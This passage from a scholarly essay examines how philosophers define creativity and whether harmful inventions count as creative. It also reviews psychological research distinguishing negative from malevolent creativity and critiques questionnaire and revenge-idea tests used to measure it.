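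The reactions to 9/11 are weaker evidence than they may seem. Pearson cites research that found curiosity was one of the main feelings that led Americans to follow the coverage. But drivers also slow down to look at a crash, which nobody calls creative. Stockhausen's and Hirst's remarks are better evidence because they concern the conception of the attacks. They show that some people felt wonder, but not that everyone who calls the attacks creative must feel it.

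A colleague of Pearson's raised this objection with a different crime. She called Bernie Madoff's investment fraud creative but said she felt nothing agreeable when she thought about it. When Pearson pressed her, she couldn't say how the fraud differed from others of its type, and she turned out to be relying on a newspaper. Pearson accepts borrowed judgments like hers if somebody who understood the case was surprised by it, and he quotes a victim who was "amazed by the complexity, the lunacy". But Madoff was running a Ponzi scheme, which pays earlier investors with later investors' money, and swindlers had been doing that for generations, so perhaps his colleague felt no surprise because the idea wasn't very creative.

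A harder case for Pearson is a bomb-disposal officer who finds a trigger unlike any she has seen. She understands it well enough to report that it is ingenious, but she feels only dread. Pearson says that torture victims and drugged criminals are too overwhelmed to judge creativity, but the officer is judging it calmly and correctly. He would have to say that she feels a flicker of interest beneath the dread. That may well be true, since it is hard to rethink something without being interested in it, but it would also be very hard to disprove.

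### Whether so thin a value excludes anything

The value condition was meant to exclude original nonsense, such as the pupil's deliberate answer that 12 and 12 make 7,363,474. All three accounts can still exclude that answer, but for different reasons. For Pearson, the teacher recognises a silly answer at once and has nothing to rethink, so the answer isn't original enough. For Brainard, a pupil who says the first number that comes into his head hasn't explored anything. If he had worked out which number nobody else would choose, he would have learned something, and his answer would meet her condition. Only Sánchez-Dorado excludes the answer for being worthless, because it shows nobody anything about arithmetic.

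So in Brainard's account and Pearson's, the value condition never excludes anything by itself. Brainard's best answer is that she derives all her conditions from the single idea of exploration and didn't propose value as a separate filter. A condition can be true of every member of a class without excluding anything that the other conditions let in. For example, the angles of every triangle in school geometry add up to 180 degrees, so nobody who has counted three sides needs to measure the angles to know that a shape is a triangle. Brainard wanted to explain why people prize creativity, and an explanation can be correct without being a test. This is a good defence of her theory, but a judge who adopts it can decide whether an invention is creative without asking what it is worth, as Hills and Bird recommended.

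Pearson can reply that he meant to defend the standard definition against evil inventions, and that he needs only one respect in which they aren't bad. He can add, correctly, that his demanding kind of originality still excludes gibberish, but then originality excludes it rather than value.

Sánchez-Dorado's condition does have some content of its own, which makes her account easier to contradict. A brilliant design locked in a drawer clarifies a tradition for nobody, so it seems to become creative only when somebody opens the drawer. She sets aside crimes that nobody has heard of because she is explaining how people use the word, not constructing an objective measure. Her best answer to the charge that her condition is empty is that "valuable" means little until someone specifies, field by field, what makes a novelty worth having. She does this in some detail for scientific models but in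 only a few sentences for crimes.

### Verdicts on five cases

In the table, somebody types the random string on purpose but means nothing by it. The thought camera is Tesla's idea as he described it in 1933. The foiled plot is new and sound, and the police stop it before anyone is hurt. The torture device is new and works. The vaccine works by a principle nobody has used before.

| Definition | Random string | Thought camera | Foiled plot | Working torture device | New vaccine |
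|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New and of real value to people (Novitz) | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| Achieves the maker's purpose (Cropley and colleagues) | No, unless nonsense was the purpose | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Improbable and useful (Simonton) | No | No | No, if usefulness means results | Yes | Yes |
| New and effective means to an end (Livingston) | No | No | Only new parts that succeeded | Yes | Yes |
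| Good of its kind (Gaut) | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Maker could reasonably expect it to work (Grant) | No | Doubtful | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Creditable exercise of certain virtues (Hawley) | No | Probably | Depends on the virtues | Depends on the virtues | Yes |
| Good for the maker | No | Doubtful | Usually not | Depends on the torturer | Usually |
| Imagined and carried through (Hills and Bird) | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
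| New and intended (Weisberg) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| New framework that makes the unlikely likely (Dorin and Korb) | No | Somewhat | Yes, if the method is new | Yes, if the method is new | Yes |
| Successful exploration (Brainard) | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Worthwhile novelty (Sánchez-Dorado) | No | Perhaps | Only if it makes people think again | Yes | Yes |
| Strikingly original and made on purpose (Pearson) | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

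Weisberg's is the only definition that plainly admits the string, because the typist intended to type it.

The thought camera divides the definitions most evenly. Those based on what the inventor did tend to count it as creative, and those based on whether the invention is any good tend not to. In *Theories of Creativity*, Langkau recommends judging the process and the product separately. She compares creativity with empathy, which often leads to kind behaviour but doesn't have to, so a theory of empathy need not also be a theory of kindness. In the same way, a creative process need not end in a creative product. On her view, a judge could call Tesla's thinking creative but not the camera, and much of the disagreement in this column would disappear.

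Two of the verdicts on the camera remain uncertain even then. Grant's condition depends on whether Tesla had reasonable grounds. Physiologists had recovered retinal images from dead animals, but these showed things the animals had seen, and Tesla had no good evidence that imagining a thing sends a picture to the eye. Sánchez-Dorado doesn't discuss the camera, but by her test it might earn a little credit, because it took the comparison between eye and camera too far and so showed how much people relied on it.

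Langkau's distinction helps less with the foiled plot. Gaut and Livingston disagree about it even if both consider only the plan, since a good plan can fail. Sánchez-Dorado finds it hard to imagine anyone calling a crime creative if it was totally ineffective or made nobody think about how people had committed earlier crimes. A failed plot can still make people think again. In August 2006, British police stopped a plot to blow up airliners before anyone had boarded, and airports began to restrict liquids because of it. If the police had kept such a plot secret, her test would probably have led to a different verdict on the same plan.

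Only Novitz's definition excludes the torture device outright. The vaccine meets every definition because it works by a new principle. By contrast, manufacturers update the flu vaccine every year to match the strains in circulation, usually by a procedure they have used many times. Each version is new and saves lives, so it counts as creative under any definition that requires only novelty and real value. Brainard would say that the manufacturers were following a formula, and Pearson would say that nobody who understands vaccines would find the result surprising.

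## Telling negative, malevolent and benevolent creativity apart

Almost everyone except Novitz counts a working torture device as creative. But those who do will still want to distinguish its inventor from a chemist whose new sedative injures the people he meant to help. Psychologists have several terms for the difference but don't use them consistently, so the same invention can fall into different categories depending on the definition.

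### Where the categories came from

The common phrase "the dark side of creativity" comes from the title of a 1993 article by Robert McLaren. According to *Povezanost kreativnosti i kriminaliteta*, Ana Penić's 2016 Zagreb master's thesis on creativity and crime, McLaren complained that people hold a flattering stereotype of creativity and overlook the part that serves bad ends. He gave the neutron bomb as an example, and discussed Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the laboratory that built the first atomic bombs. He argued that nobody can understand creative work apart from its moral setting and the maker's intentions. Cropley and Cropley list an earlier work on the subject, a 1988 work by Nebel.

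*Positive and negative creativity in groups, institutions, and organizations* (James, Clark and Cropanzano, 1999) is about creativity in workplaces, where people can direct it toward good or bad ends. Cropley and Cropley quote its description of the bad kind as creativity with "the intent to harm, hinder, harass, destroy, or achieve unfair or undeserved advantage". This definition requires intent, but not necessarily intent to harm. A salesman who invents a way to collect his colleagues' commissions is negatively creative even if he doesn't want to harm them.

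In 2008 Cropley, Kaufman and Cropley introduced the term "malevolent creativity" for the creativity of people who want to do deliberate harm. By their definition, it differs from benevolent creativity only in its purpose. The term was useful, but it left the scope of "negative creativity" unclear. The older term could still cover everything James and his colleagues had put under it, including deliberate harm, or it could cover only the cases that weren't malevolent.

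### Whether negative creativity needs intent

Most recent authors define negative creativity more narrowly, but they disagree about what it still covers. Perchtold-Stefan, Rietzschel and Baas, in *Generating, evaluating, endorsing, and implementing malevolent creativity*, define it as ideas that "unintentionally or carelessly cause harm". They cite the 1999 paper for this, although that paper's definition centers on intent. Their example is someone who skips office work in creative ways that harm his colleagues, and they contrast him with someone who creatively sabotages a colleague to get a promotion. The first person surely knows that other people will have to do his work, so the harm isn't accidental, and "carelessly" fits only in the sense that he doesn't care about it.

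Tadik, Bahar and Runco (2025), in *The Social Context of Malevolent Creativity*, quote the 1999 definition, which requires intent, but a few paragraphs later write that negative creativity may involve the unintended bad consequences of well-meant work. Penić similarly allows negative creativity to include the accidental results of good intentions, then on the next page warns readers to keep the two apart.

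*Interactive Association of Negative Creative Thinking and Malevolent Creative Thinking* defines negative creative thinking in a third way, as the pursuit of selfish goals by "new pathways that do not harm others". On this definition, the skiver is negatively creative only if his work can go undone without harming others. *Imperative of assessing negative creativity in design* uses the term for creativity that leads to bad outcomes, whatever the designer intended.

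The meaning of "malevolent" is more stable, but it also varies. Ceballos, Sweet and Westerberg (2026), in *Self-Reports of Past Malevolent Behavior and Narcissism as Predictors of Malevolent Creativity*, say that the term now typically covers original ideas that people use to deliberately harm others "and/or gain an advantage" by manipulation, threat or harm. This definition includes some of the unfair advantage that the narrower term had left out.

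A judge can settle most of these cases by asking whether the plan would still have worked if nobody had been hurt. The skiver's plan would, because he only wants the afternoon off, but the saboteur's would not, because he gets the promotion only if his colleague fails. Creativity is malevolent if the maker wants the harm or needs it to reach his goal. If he foresees the harm and accepts it as a side effect of getting something he wants for himself, "negative" is the better word. Harm that nobody foresaw is best described as unforeseen, since calling the creativity negative suggests a fault the maker may not have.

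### Motive and effect

A judge needs to record both the intention behind a creation and its effects. In *Creativity and Crime*, Cropley and Cropley set out the possible combinations of the motives for producing something new and the effects it has. If each can be good or bad, there are four combinations. Somebody can mean well and do good, for example by developing a successful vaccine. Somebody can also mean well and do harm, like the chemist with the sedative, or mean harm and do it, like the torturer. The remaining combination is a bad motive with a good effect. Suppose a thief discovers that scanning a pallet twice makes a warehouse's computer write it off as damaged. When the firm catches him, it finds that the same fault has been losing it far more stock than he took.

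The grid helps because it keeps a judge from inferring the motive from the result, but it needs a rule about which effects to count. David Cropley (2010), in *Summary*, illustrates unintended harm with Jenner and Pasteur, whose work on immunity he believes made the idea of biological warfare possible. This seems a poor example. British officers at Fort Pitt gave Native American envoys blankets from a smallpox hospital in 1763, 33 years before Jenner's first vaccination, so the idea already existed. Even if Jenner had inspired it, somebody else would have had to decide to spread a disease on purpose, and that decision has its own motive. If every later use of an idea counted among its effects, hardly any important discovery would stay in the good half of the grid.

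### Four harmful creations

Suppose the warehouse thief is a clerk who wants coffee to sell. He gains an undeserved advantage, so he is negatively creative by the 1999 definition. His plan would work just as well if the firm had been about to throw the coffee away, so he isn't malevolent on the test above. If he uses the same trick to dump the coffee in a river because the firm refused him a promotion, he is malevolent. If an auditor stops him on the first night and the coffee goes back on the shelf, his motive is the same, but a judge who classifies by results has no harm to classify.

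A poison-pen campaign is a clearer case. From 1920, people in the English town of Littlehampton received obscene letters that appeared to come from Rose Gooding. Gooding went to prison twice before investigators established that a neighbour, Edith Swan, was writing the letters and addressing some of them to herself. Anonymous abuse was not new, but making herself a victim was ingenious. The scheme depended on somebody else taking the blame, so it would have been malevolent even if none of the letters had arrived.

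Thalidomide is harder to classify. The West German company Grünenthal began selling it as a sedative in 1957. Pregnant women took it for morning sickness, and thousands of babies were born with severe malformations, which nobody had intended. But doctors had been reporting nerve damage in adult patients since 1959, and the company kept the drug on the market until November 1961. David Cropley's account includes well-meaning people who blind themselves to the dangers of their work because it fascinates them or because they believe in it too firmly to question it. That may describe some of those involved, and others may simply have been protecting sales. Either way, the carelessness was mostly in testing and selling the drug, so it would be odd to call the chemistry negatively creative because of it. A classification based on results would also change over time. In 1964 a doctor in Jerusalem,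 Jacob Sheskin, found that thalidomide relieved a painful complication of leprosy, and doctors now use it against a cancer of the bone marrow.

The last case is a weapon built for defence. When the Soviet Union invaded Finland in 1939, Finnish soldiers threw bottles of burning fuel at the tanks. Fighters in Spain had already used such bottles, but the Finns strapped storm matches to the sides so that nobody had to keep a rag alight in the wind. The soldiers meant to hurt the crews, and the plan depended on doing so. The invention therefore fits the wording of the usual definitions of malevolent creativity, but it also fits benevolent creativity, which Tadik and colleagues describe as creativity for personal or group benefit.

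One could avoid this result by reserving "malevolent" for people who want harm for its own sake. But that would exclude most terrorists, who kill for a cause, and the term was invented partly to describe terrorism. One could instead reserve it for unjustified harm. That gives the right answer about the Finns, but only because the judge has already decided who was in the right. The soldiers differ from a terrorist using the same weapon in whom they attacked and why, not in their psychology, so the judge has to defend the distinction on moral grounds.

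In the table, each column gives one meaning of a term, and malevolence is tested by whether the plan needed somebody to suffer.

| Creation | Negative, if the maker must intend harm or unfair gain | Negative, if the harm must be careless or unintended | Negative, if a harmful result is enough | Malevolent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The clerk's theft | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Swan's letters | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
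| Thalidomide | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| The Finnish bottle | Yes, read literally | No | Yes, for the crews | Yes, read literally |

The three meanings of "negative" agree only about the theft.

The judge's own side matters most in the last row. James and Taylor (2010) write in *Positive Creativity and Negative Creativity (and Unintended Consequences)* that "what is useful to me could be either useless or harmful to you". Cropley and Cropley admit that people who break the law for purposes that society approves of are hard to classify. In occupied Paris, the teenage forger Adolfo Kaminsky helped hide Jews from deportation by using lactic acid to remove supposedly indelible ink from identity papers. A police officer of the time would have called this a creative crime. The officer and the families Kaminsky saved could have agreed on everything he did and intended, and still disagreed about whether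 his motive was good. Penić suggests settling such disputes by asking what benefits most people, but that would not help a small minority with a hostile government. It is better for the judge to say whose harm and benefit she is counting.

### Whether creativity has a dark side at all

The psychologist Mark Runco (2010) argues in *Creativity Has No Dark Side* that these labels wrongly treat good and bad as qualities of creativity itself. He accepts that creative products and efforts can be malevolent, but says that this shows in their impact. He compares calling creativity dark to calling hammers evil because people can knock things down with them. He also appeals to parsimony, the principle that a theory should include only what it needs. On his view, a theory of creativity needs to explain how people arrive at new ideas and can leave out what those ideas cause. He attributes what other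 psychologists call the dark side to values and decisions that accompany creative work.

The argument relies on the creative process being "essentially blind". Tadik and colleagues, one of whom is Runco, describe a view in which people first generate ideas without applying moral standards and then select among them. A student with a noisy roommate might think of buying earplugs, asking for quiet hours, and cutting the cable to the speakers. On this view, all three ideas come from the same search, and her morals matter only when she chooses.

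That picture fits the student better than it fits Edith Swan, who presumably started out wanting to get a neighbour into trouble and then looked for a way to do it. Penić, who largely follows Runco, also notes that people go back and forth between having ideas and evaluating them, and are likely to explore further in the direction of an idea that suits their values. Their values therefore guide the search after the first round. *Moral Disengagement and Malevolent Creativity* (Segatta, Pozzoli and Agnoli, 2025) proposes that moral disengagement, the habit of excusing oneself from one's own standards, affects how originality and malevolence are related while people are still generating ideas. If so, values come in earlier than the two-stage picture allows. Runco could fairly answer that values guide creative abilities without being part of them, as a carpenter's plans guide the hammer, but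 this defends only the modest claim that good and bad people use the same abilities.

Runco's opponents mostly accept that claim. Cropley, Kaufman and Cropley said in 2008 that the same principles govern both kinds of creativity, and Ceballos and colleagues cite research that found similar brain activity when people think up harmful ideas and when they think creatively in general. They reply that general creativity explains too little, because it mainly predicts how many harmful ideas a person will produce and is unrelated to the emotions, personality traits and circumstances that also matter. In their own study of 248 students, narcissism and past malevolent behaviour helped to predict how malevolent and original the students' revenge ideas were, although the full model explained only about nine per cent of the variation.

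These findings are a good reason to study malevolent creativity separately, but only a weak objection to Runco, who already held that character and values make the difference. A result from Tadik and colleagues is a slight problem for both sides. Among 217 students, they found no evidence that morality changed the relation between creativity and malevolent ideas, though one might expect students with stronger morals to suppress such ideas. But the students were only writing answers for course credit, and writing down a cruel idea is very different from choosing to act on it.

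*Malevolent Creativity and Malevolent Innovation* distinguishes malevolent creativity, which is having a novel, harmful idea, from malevolent innovation, which is carrying it out. This distinction fits Runco's view fairly well, since it places the damage after the decision. It also matters when judging a person, because a novelist who invents a perfect murder has had the idea but does not intend to hurt anybody.

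The remaining disagreement is largely practical. According to Penić, Runco worries that talk of a dark side will make people afraid to encourage creative individuals. A teacher or employer choosing talented people has good reason to share that worry and to assess ability without a moral label. Police officers, however, have reasons to study negative creativity. Cropley and Cropley repeat several from James and Taylor, including identifying situations that are vulnerable to it and not wasting effort guarding against the wrong threat. For that work it helps to know whether an offender wants a victim to suffer, because a thief may give up when the coffee is locked away, but somebody who wants revenge on the firm will look for another way to get it.

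Neither approach helps a drug regulator much, because she deals mainly with people who mean well. She has to classify drugs by their results before all the results are known.

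## Measuring malevolent creativity in people

Psychologists can rarely observe malevolent creativity directly, because few people sabotage a colleague in front of a researcher. Instead, they ask people how often they have harmful ideas, or provoke people and count the harmful ideas they come up with.

Measuring harm and originality together is hard. *A New Tool to Measure Malevolent Creativity* (Hao, Tang and colleagues, 2016) describes three earlier attempts. Some researchers asked people for ways to slander a competitor in front of a client and counted the answers, but some answers to such a question are harmless. Others asked for unusual uses of a brick and picked out the malicious ones, such as hitting somebody with it, which is harmful but hardly original. A third team had raters score every idea from 0 to 5 for malevolence and for originality, and kept only ideas that scored at least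 3 on both. This method fits the concept of malevolent creativity best, but it left very few ideas, and sometimes none.

### Asking people about their habits

Hao and colleagues wanted a quick measure that covered everyday deceit as well as cruelty. They collected 20 kinds of behaviour from earlier research and experts, and dropped seven as redundant. The remaining 13 became the questions in the Malevolent Creativity Behavior Scale. Each question begins "How often do you", and people answer from 0 ("never") to 4 ("usually"), so totals range from 0 to 52.

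Six questions are about hurting people, such as thinking of revenge after unfair treatment. Four are about lying, such as making up a lie to simplify a problem or finding ways to hide misdeeds. Three are about playing tricks, including pranks and ideas that skirt the rules. The researchers found these three groups by analysing the answers of 908 Chinese volunteers. Cronbach's alpha, which shows how well the answers to a set of questions agree and is usually between 0 and 1, was 0.80 for hurting people and 0.76 for lying, but only 0.61 for playing tricks.

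In the same sample, scores on the scale correlated 0.50 with a questionnaire on aggression and 0.24 with one on how often people have ideas of any kind. The square of a correlation is the share of variation that two measures have in common, so the scale shares 25 per cent of its variation with the aggression questionnaire and about 6 per cent with the one on ideas.

The wording of the questions helps to explain this. Only two of the 13 mention newness or originality, one about new ways to punish people and one about original sabotage. A third, about ideas for when conventional ways fail, comes close. Suppose a man tells his boss the same lie about the traffic every morning and always covers it up in the same way. He could answer "usually" to all four questions about lying and get 16 points, more than the average total of 10.6 in a later sample made up mostly of students. Somebody who devised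 a single brilliant fraud and otherwise behaved well would score close to 0, because the scale measures how often people do things, not how inventively they do them.

One question on the scale is about ideas for hurting oneself, which doesn't fit a definition of malevolence as harming others. In their 2025 review, Perchtold-Stefan and colleagues add that the scale mixes having ideas with acting on them. It also mixes wanting to punish somebody with lying to get out of a difficulty, though the lying may be negative rather than malevolent creativity. People may also not admit to malice, a problem that Hao and colleagues acknowledge affects all self-reports.

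To check the scale against performance, they gave it to another 128 people along with a short story in which Wei bumps into Ming, breaks his computer, blames him and runs off. Participants had to think of ways for Ming to take revenge without Wei finding out. Their scores on the scale correlated 0.27 with the number of ideas they wrote. Nobody rated the ideas for originality, so the study doesn't show whether people with higher scores also had more original ideas.

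### Asking people to plan revenge

In *Creative, Antagonistic, and Angry?* (2020), Perchtold-Stefan, Fink and colleagues at the University of Graz developed a fuller test, the Malevolent Creativity Test, which presents four everyday provocations. In one, a neighbour promises to pay for help with renovating a flat, then denies making the agreement. In the others, a rude classmate spills coffee on an expensive book, a roommate throws a party in exam season, and a romantic rival behaves unfairly.

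Participants imagine each situation happening to them. They then have three minutes to list as many original ways as they can to get back at the culprit without being found out. The researchers tell them that the situation is hypothetical and that they may write things they would never do.

Four raters read the answers and set aside ideas with no malice, which were about 9 per cent of the total in the original study. They rate the others from 1 to 4 for both malevolence and originality. For malevolence, talking badly about the culprit gets 1, for example, and framing him for a crime gets 4. The main score is the number of malevolent ideas with an average originality of at least 2, which the researchers call "moderately original".

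Suppose a participant writes down four ideas about the neighbour. The ideas and ratings below are invented.

| Idea | Malevolence (four raters) | Originality (four raters) | Adds to the number of malevolent ideas | Adds to the main score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask him for the money again, in writing | No malice | Not needed | No | No |
| Stop greeting him on the stairs | 1, 1, 1, 1 (average 1) | 1, 1, 1, 1 (average 1) | Yes | No |
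| Tell the other tenants that he doesn't pay | 2, 1, 2, 1 (average 1.5) | 1, 2, 1, 1 (average 1.25) | Yes | No |
| Put up posters inviting the whole street to a free breakfast at his flat | 2, 2, 1, 2 (average 1.75) | 3, 2, 3, 3 (average 2.75) | Yes | Yes |

She has three malevolent ideas and a main score of 1. Her malevolence averages (1 + 1.5 + 1.75) ÷ 3, or about 1.4, and her originality averages (1 + 1.25 + 2.75) ÷ 3, or about 1.7. Participants in the original study averaged about 1.5 on the main score for this story and 2.15 for malevolence over the whole test, so she is a little less inventive and much less malevolent than they were.

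The breakfast would earn one point no matter how cruel it was, because the main score requires only some malice. A small difference in originality can matter more, since an idea that every rater scores 2 for originality earns a point, while one scored 2, 2, 2 and 1 averages 1.75 and earns nothing.

Fu and Zhang (2022), in *The inhibitory effect of moral emotions on malevolent creativity*, used a different rule, under which greater harmfulness does raise the score. They measured how many standard deviations each participant was from the sample's average in number of ideas, originality and harmfulness, and added the three results. Someone who is one standard deviation above average in harmfulness and average in the other two scores 0 + 0 + 1 = 1, the same as someone who is one standard deviation above average in originality and average in the other two. A participant can therefore make up for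 less original ideas by making them more harmful. Two studies that both report "malevolent creativity" may therefore rank the same people differently.

### Fluent, antagonistic and angry people

Perchtold-Stefan and colleagues gave their test to 105 people, 88 per cent of them students, along with a standard test of producing ordinary ideas. The main score correlated 0.36 with the number of ordinary ideas, 0.42 with antagonism (a personality trait that includes deceitfulness, manipulativeness and grandiosity) and 0.30 with how angry people said they were on arrival. Each of the three predicted the score independently of the others, and together they accounted for 28 per cent of the variation.

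The finding about anger comes from comparing calm people with slightly irritated ones. The average anger rating was 1.36 on a scale from 1 to 7, so most participants were hardly angry, and the researchers had excluded one person whose anger was more than five standard deviations above the average. They also didn't irritate anyone on purpose, so the finding can't show that anger caused the higher scores.

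Participants wrote an average of 16.4 malevolent ideas over the four stories, but only 5.4 of them were original enough to count. Men had higher main scores than women (6.3 versus 4.6), but the difference was no longer statistically significant once the researchers took personality into account.

The later American study by Ceballos and colleagues explained much less of the variation in scores. Scores correlated only 0.17 with narcissism and 0.18 with past behaviour, measured with the scale by Hao and colleagues. They had no detectable relationship with two related traits, Machiavellianism (a readiness to manipulate people) and psychopathy. Past behaviour explained 2.6 percentage points more of the variation than the other measures did alone. How provoked the students felt did not reliably add to that.

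The full Austrian model explained 33 per cent of the variation, compared with 9 per cent in the American study. One likely reason is that the Austrians tested people's ability to produce ideas, while the Americans used a single question about how creative people thought they were. The Americans also used only the story about the neighbour. Ceballos and colleagues point out that even the small link with past behaviour may be overstated, because the scale includes questions about thinking of revenge, which is also what people do in the test.

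They also excluded two students for not following the instructions, one of whom had written that they would not seek revenge. This makes sense in a study of how well people can invent ways to do harm, but it removes two of the most informative answers about how malevolent the students are.

### The overlap with ordinary creativity

Malevolent creativity had a correlation of 0.36 with the number of ordinary ideas people produced, so the two measures share about 13 per cent of their variation. People who come up with many ideas tend to come up with more malicious ones too, but most of the variation in malevolent scores has some other source. People whose ordinary ideas were more original did not have noticeably more original ideas for revenge. This last finding is weak evidence, though, because the ordinary test encouraged people to produce many varied ideas, not original ones, and the researchers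 could rate originality in only one part of it.

Thinking of calming ways to look at an upsetting event seems to be closer to ordinary creativity. Perchtold-Stefan and colleagues cite correlations of up to 0.61 between the two. *Failure to reappraise* (2021), by Perchtold-Stefan, Fink and colleagues, compared this ability directly with inventing revenge by testing 73 female students on both, at least a week apart. In one of the calming exercises, a friend who promised to water your plants while you are away has let them die because the journey was too long. Participants had to think of as many ways as possible to see this that would make them less angry.

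Women who thought of many forms of revenge also tended to think of many ways to calm down. But those whose revenge ideas were especially harmful produced fewer valid calming thoughts, and those who were more inventive at harming people included more revenge in their attempts to calm down. This fits Runco's view that good and bad people use the same abilities, but a test of ordinary creativity would not have detected the tendency towards harm.

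Tadik and colleagues found a closer relationship among their American students, with correlations of 0.42 for the number of ordinary ideas and 0.49 for their originality. But their measures overlapped, because they took the ordinary scores from a set of everyday problems and also counted harmful answers to the same problems towards malevolent creativity. A student who wrote many answers had more chances to raise both scores.

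### Personality against circumstances

The largest summary of the evidence is *Antecedents of malevolent creativity* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a meta-analysis that statistically combines the results of 55 studies with 21,619 participants. Malevolent creativity had an average correlation of 0.34 with hostile or manipulative traits, such as aggression and narcissism, and 0.26 with adverse circumstances, such as unfair treatment or social exclusion. It had a small negative correlation (−0.14) with traits such as conscientiousness and honesty. Zhu and colleagues conclude that personality matters more than circumstances.

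That conclusion is hard to accept once the results are separated by instrument.

| Average correlation with | Malevolent Creativity Behavior Scale | Tests of inventing revenge |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile traits | 0.40 | 0.17 |
| Adverse circumstances | 0.06 | 0.42 |

Traits predict scores on the scale about as well as circumstances predict scores on the tests, so neither is clearly more important. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the scale measures calculated malice that comes from a stable character, while the tests measure malice in response to a provocation.

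There is also a simpler explanation. In a typical trait study that uses the scale, people fill in two questionnaires about themselves, and some of the questions are much alike. Ten minutes of unfair treatment by a researcher may well affect the ideas people write down next, but it can hardly change how often they have lied in the past few years. Both explanations could be true. The figure of 0.17 is the least certain in the table because it comes from only five studies.

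Results also vary widely around these averages. Zhu and colleagues estimate that a new study of hostile traits could find a correlation anywhere between −0.22 and 0.90. The traits seem to predict harm better than originality. They correlated 0.40 with people's answers to the questions about hurting others, but only 0.16 with ratings of how original their ideas were, which was not reliably different from zero. There is therefore little evidence that hostile people are more inventive about causing harm.

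### Provocation, guilt and childhood

Experiments are better evidence about the effects of circumstances, because the researcher decides who experiences them. Tadik and colleagues describe an early one in which students alphabetized a list of names to earn up to six lottery tickets. Half received all six, and the others received none. Those who received none then produced more malevolent ideas. Perchtold-Stefan and colleagues describe another experiment in their review, in which people whom the researchers had made to feel excluded thought of more creative revenge against people who had no part in the exclusion.

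Fu and Zhang tried to reduce malevolent creativity instead. They randomly assigned 111 participants, most of them women, to write about something they felt guilty about, something they were grateful for, or their day. Everybody then did the task about Ming's broken computer. People who had written about guilt scored about 0.9 standard deviations lower than those who had described their day, and people who had written about gratitude scored about 0.6 lower. (The paper gives effect sizes of around 2.5, but these figures match the standard deviations of the groups, not the differences between them.)

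This is a substantial effect for 15 minutes of writing, but it may not last, and it may not be an effect on creativity. People who have just written at least 150 words about something they regret might still think of cruel ideas but be embarrassed to write them down, and the test can't separate having fewer ideas from reporting fewer.

Tadik and colleagues tested whether ordinary people would turn to malice without anyone suggesting it, so they didn't mention revenge. Students solved three problems with an unfair or disturbing setting, such as a hostile manager who misrepresents their work, and three everyday problems, such as how to tell a friend that the meal he cooked tastes bad. They averaged 1.61 ideas that were both harmful and original on the unfair or disturbing problems and 0.77 on the everyday ones, a difference of about 0.4 standard deviations.

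This is harder to interpret because all the students did the unfair problems first, then answered questions about their own good deeds, and only then did the everyday problems. By then they may have been tired or feeling more virtuous. The problems also differed in kind, because there are more ways to harm a manager than to harm a friend when commenting on dinner. Even so, students came up with about as many malicious ideas for the bad meal as for a roommate who plays loud music (0.42 ideas against 0.46).

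Li, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Childhood trauma and malevolent creativity*, surveyed 1,501 Chinese students. Those who recalled more childhood abuse or neglect scored higher on Hao and colleagues' malevolent creativity scale. In their statistical model, lower confidence, hope, optimism and resilience accounted for part of the link, and for more of it among men. But the students answered all the questions about themselves at one time. A student in a bleak mood might remember a worse childhood, feel less hopeful and admit to more malice, which would produce the same pattern even if childhood had no effect.

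### Prisoners and prison officers

Hao and colleagues suggested testing their scale on convicted criminals, whose malevolence is less in doubt than students'. Szabó, Körmendi and colleagues tested it on 130 men in a maximum-security prison in Oradea, Romania (*Personality Traits as Predictors of Malevolent Creative Ideation in Offenders*, 2022). They expected the most experienced and the most violent criminals to score highest.

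Men with more convictions did not always score higher on the questions about hurting people, where the maximum is 24. Men with one conviction averaged 2.2, those with two or three averaged 4.8, and the next group up averaged 6.8. But the men with the most convictions averaged only 4.0, which was not reliably different from any other group. Men first convicted between the ages of 16 and 20 scored higher (6.1) than those first convicted later (3.2). Violent offenders scored lower than non-violent ones (3.4 against 4.7), contrary to what the researchers expected. Perhaps this is because violence often takes little planning, whereas fraud requires a steady supply of new ideas.

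Machiavellianism was the only trait that predicted the answers about hurting people. Both Machiavellianism and the men's belief in their own abilities predicted the answers about lying.

The study compared prisoners only with each other, so it can't show whether prisoners are more malevolently creative than other people. The men also had a reason to play down their malice, because the study's first author worked at the prison. The prisoners filled in the scale and didn't take the revenge test, although Ceballos and colleagues cite the study as showing that experienced criminals do better on that test. Reporting frequent thoughts of hurting people doesn't show that a man is good at inventing ways to do it.

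The review by Perchtold-Stefan and colleagues mentions that police officers who worked in a maximum-security prison did significantly better than the inmates at inventing malevolent ideas. The reviewers suggest that the officers had learned many such ideas by watching criminals. The officers may also have been more willing to cooperate with researchers. Either way, the result casts doubt on using the test to find dangerous people.

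### Harm in place of usefulness

*Field dependent-independent cognitive style as a predictor of malevolent creativity* notes that panels judging creative products normally rate originality and appropriateness, the two parts of the standard definition of creativity. In the revenge tests, raters judge originality and malevolence instead. Of the 187 results that Zhu and colleagues collected on hostile traits and adverse circumstances, 30 used a rating of malevolence or harmfulness as the measure, and only two used a rating of usefulness.

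A plan that would do harm if it worked may still be unlikely to work. This is a problem for anyone who defends the tests with the functional model, arguing that harm makes an idea useful here because the participant's purpose is to take revenge. Suppose a participant proposes training the neighbour's parrot to recite the sum he owes. The raters would probably find this original and slightly malicious, so it would earn a point. But she would need months alone with the parrot, and as soon as it spoke, the neighbour would know who had taught it. The instructions tell participants to avoid revenge that leads back to them, but the raters don't score whether their ideas do this.

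The main score therefore counts ideas that are new and malicious, whether or not they are effective. Hills and Bird could accept it as a rough measure of creativity directed at harm, since they don't require a creative idea to be effective. It would not qualify as one under Livingston's account or the functional model, because it omits the part of their value condition that separates a clever plan from a hopeless one. High scores on these tests are not evidence that malevolent ideas meet that condition.

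The scoring also gives no credit for solutions that are clever but kind. Some participants in Graz ignored the instruction to take revenge. One decided that the real problem was the lack of a written promise from the neighbour, and another decided to count the work as a good deed. If the neighbour is never going to pay, these may be the most useful answers anybody gave. Leaving them out is reasonable in a measure of malevolence, but it means a low score doesn't show that somebody is bad at solving problems.

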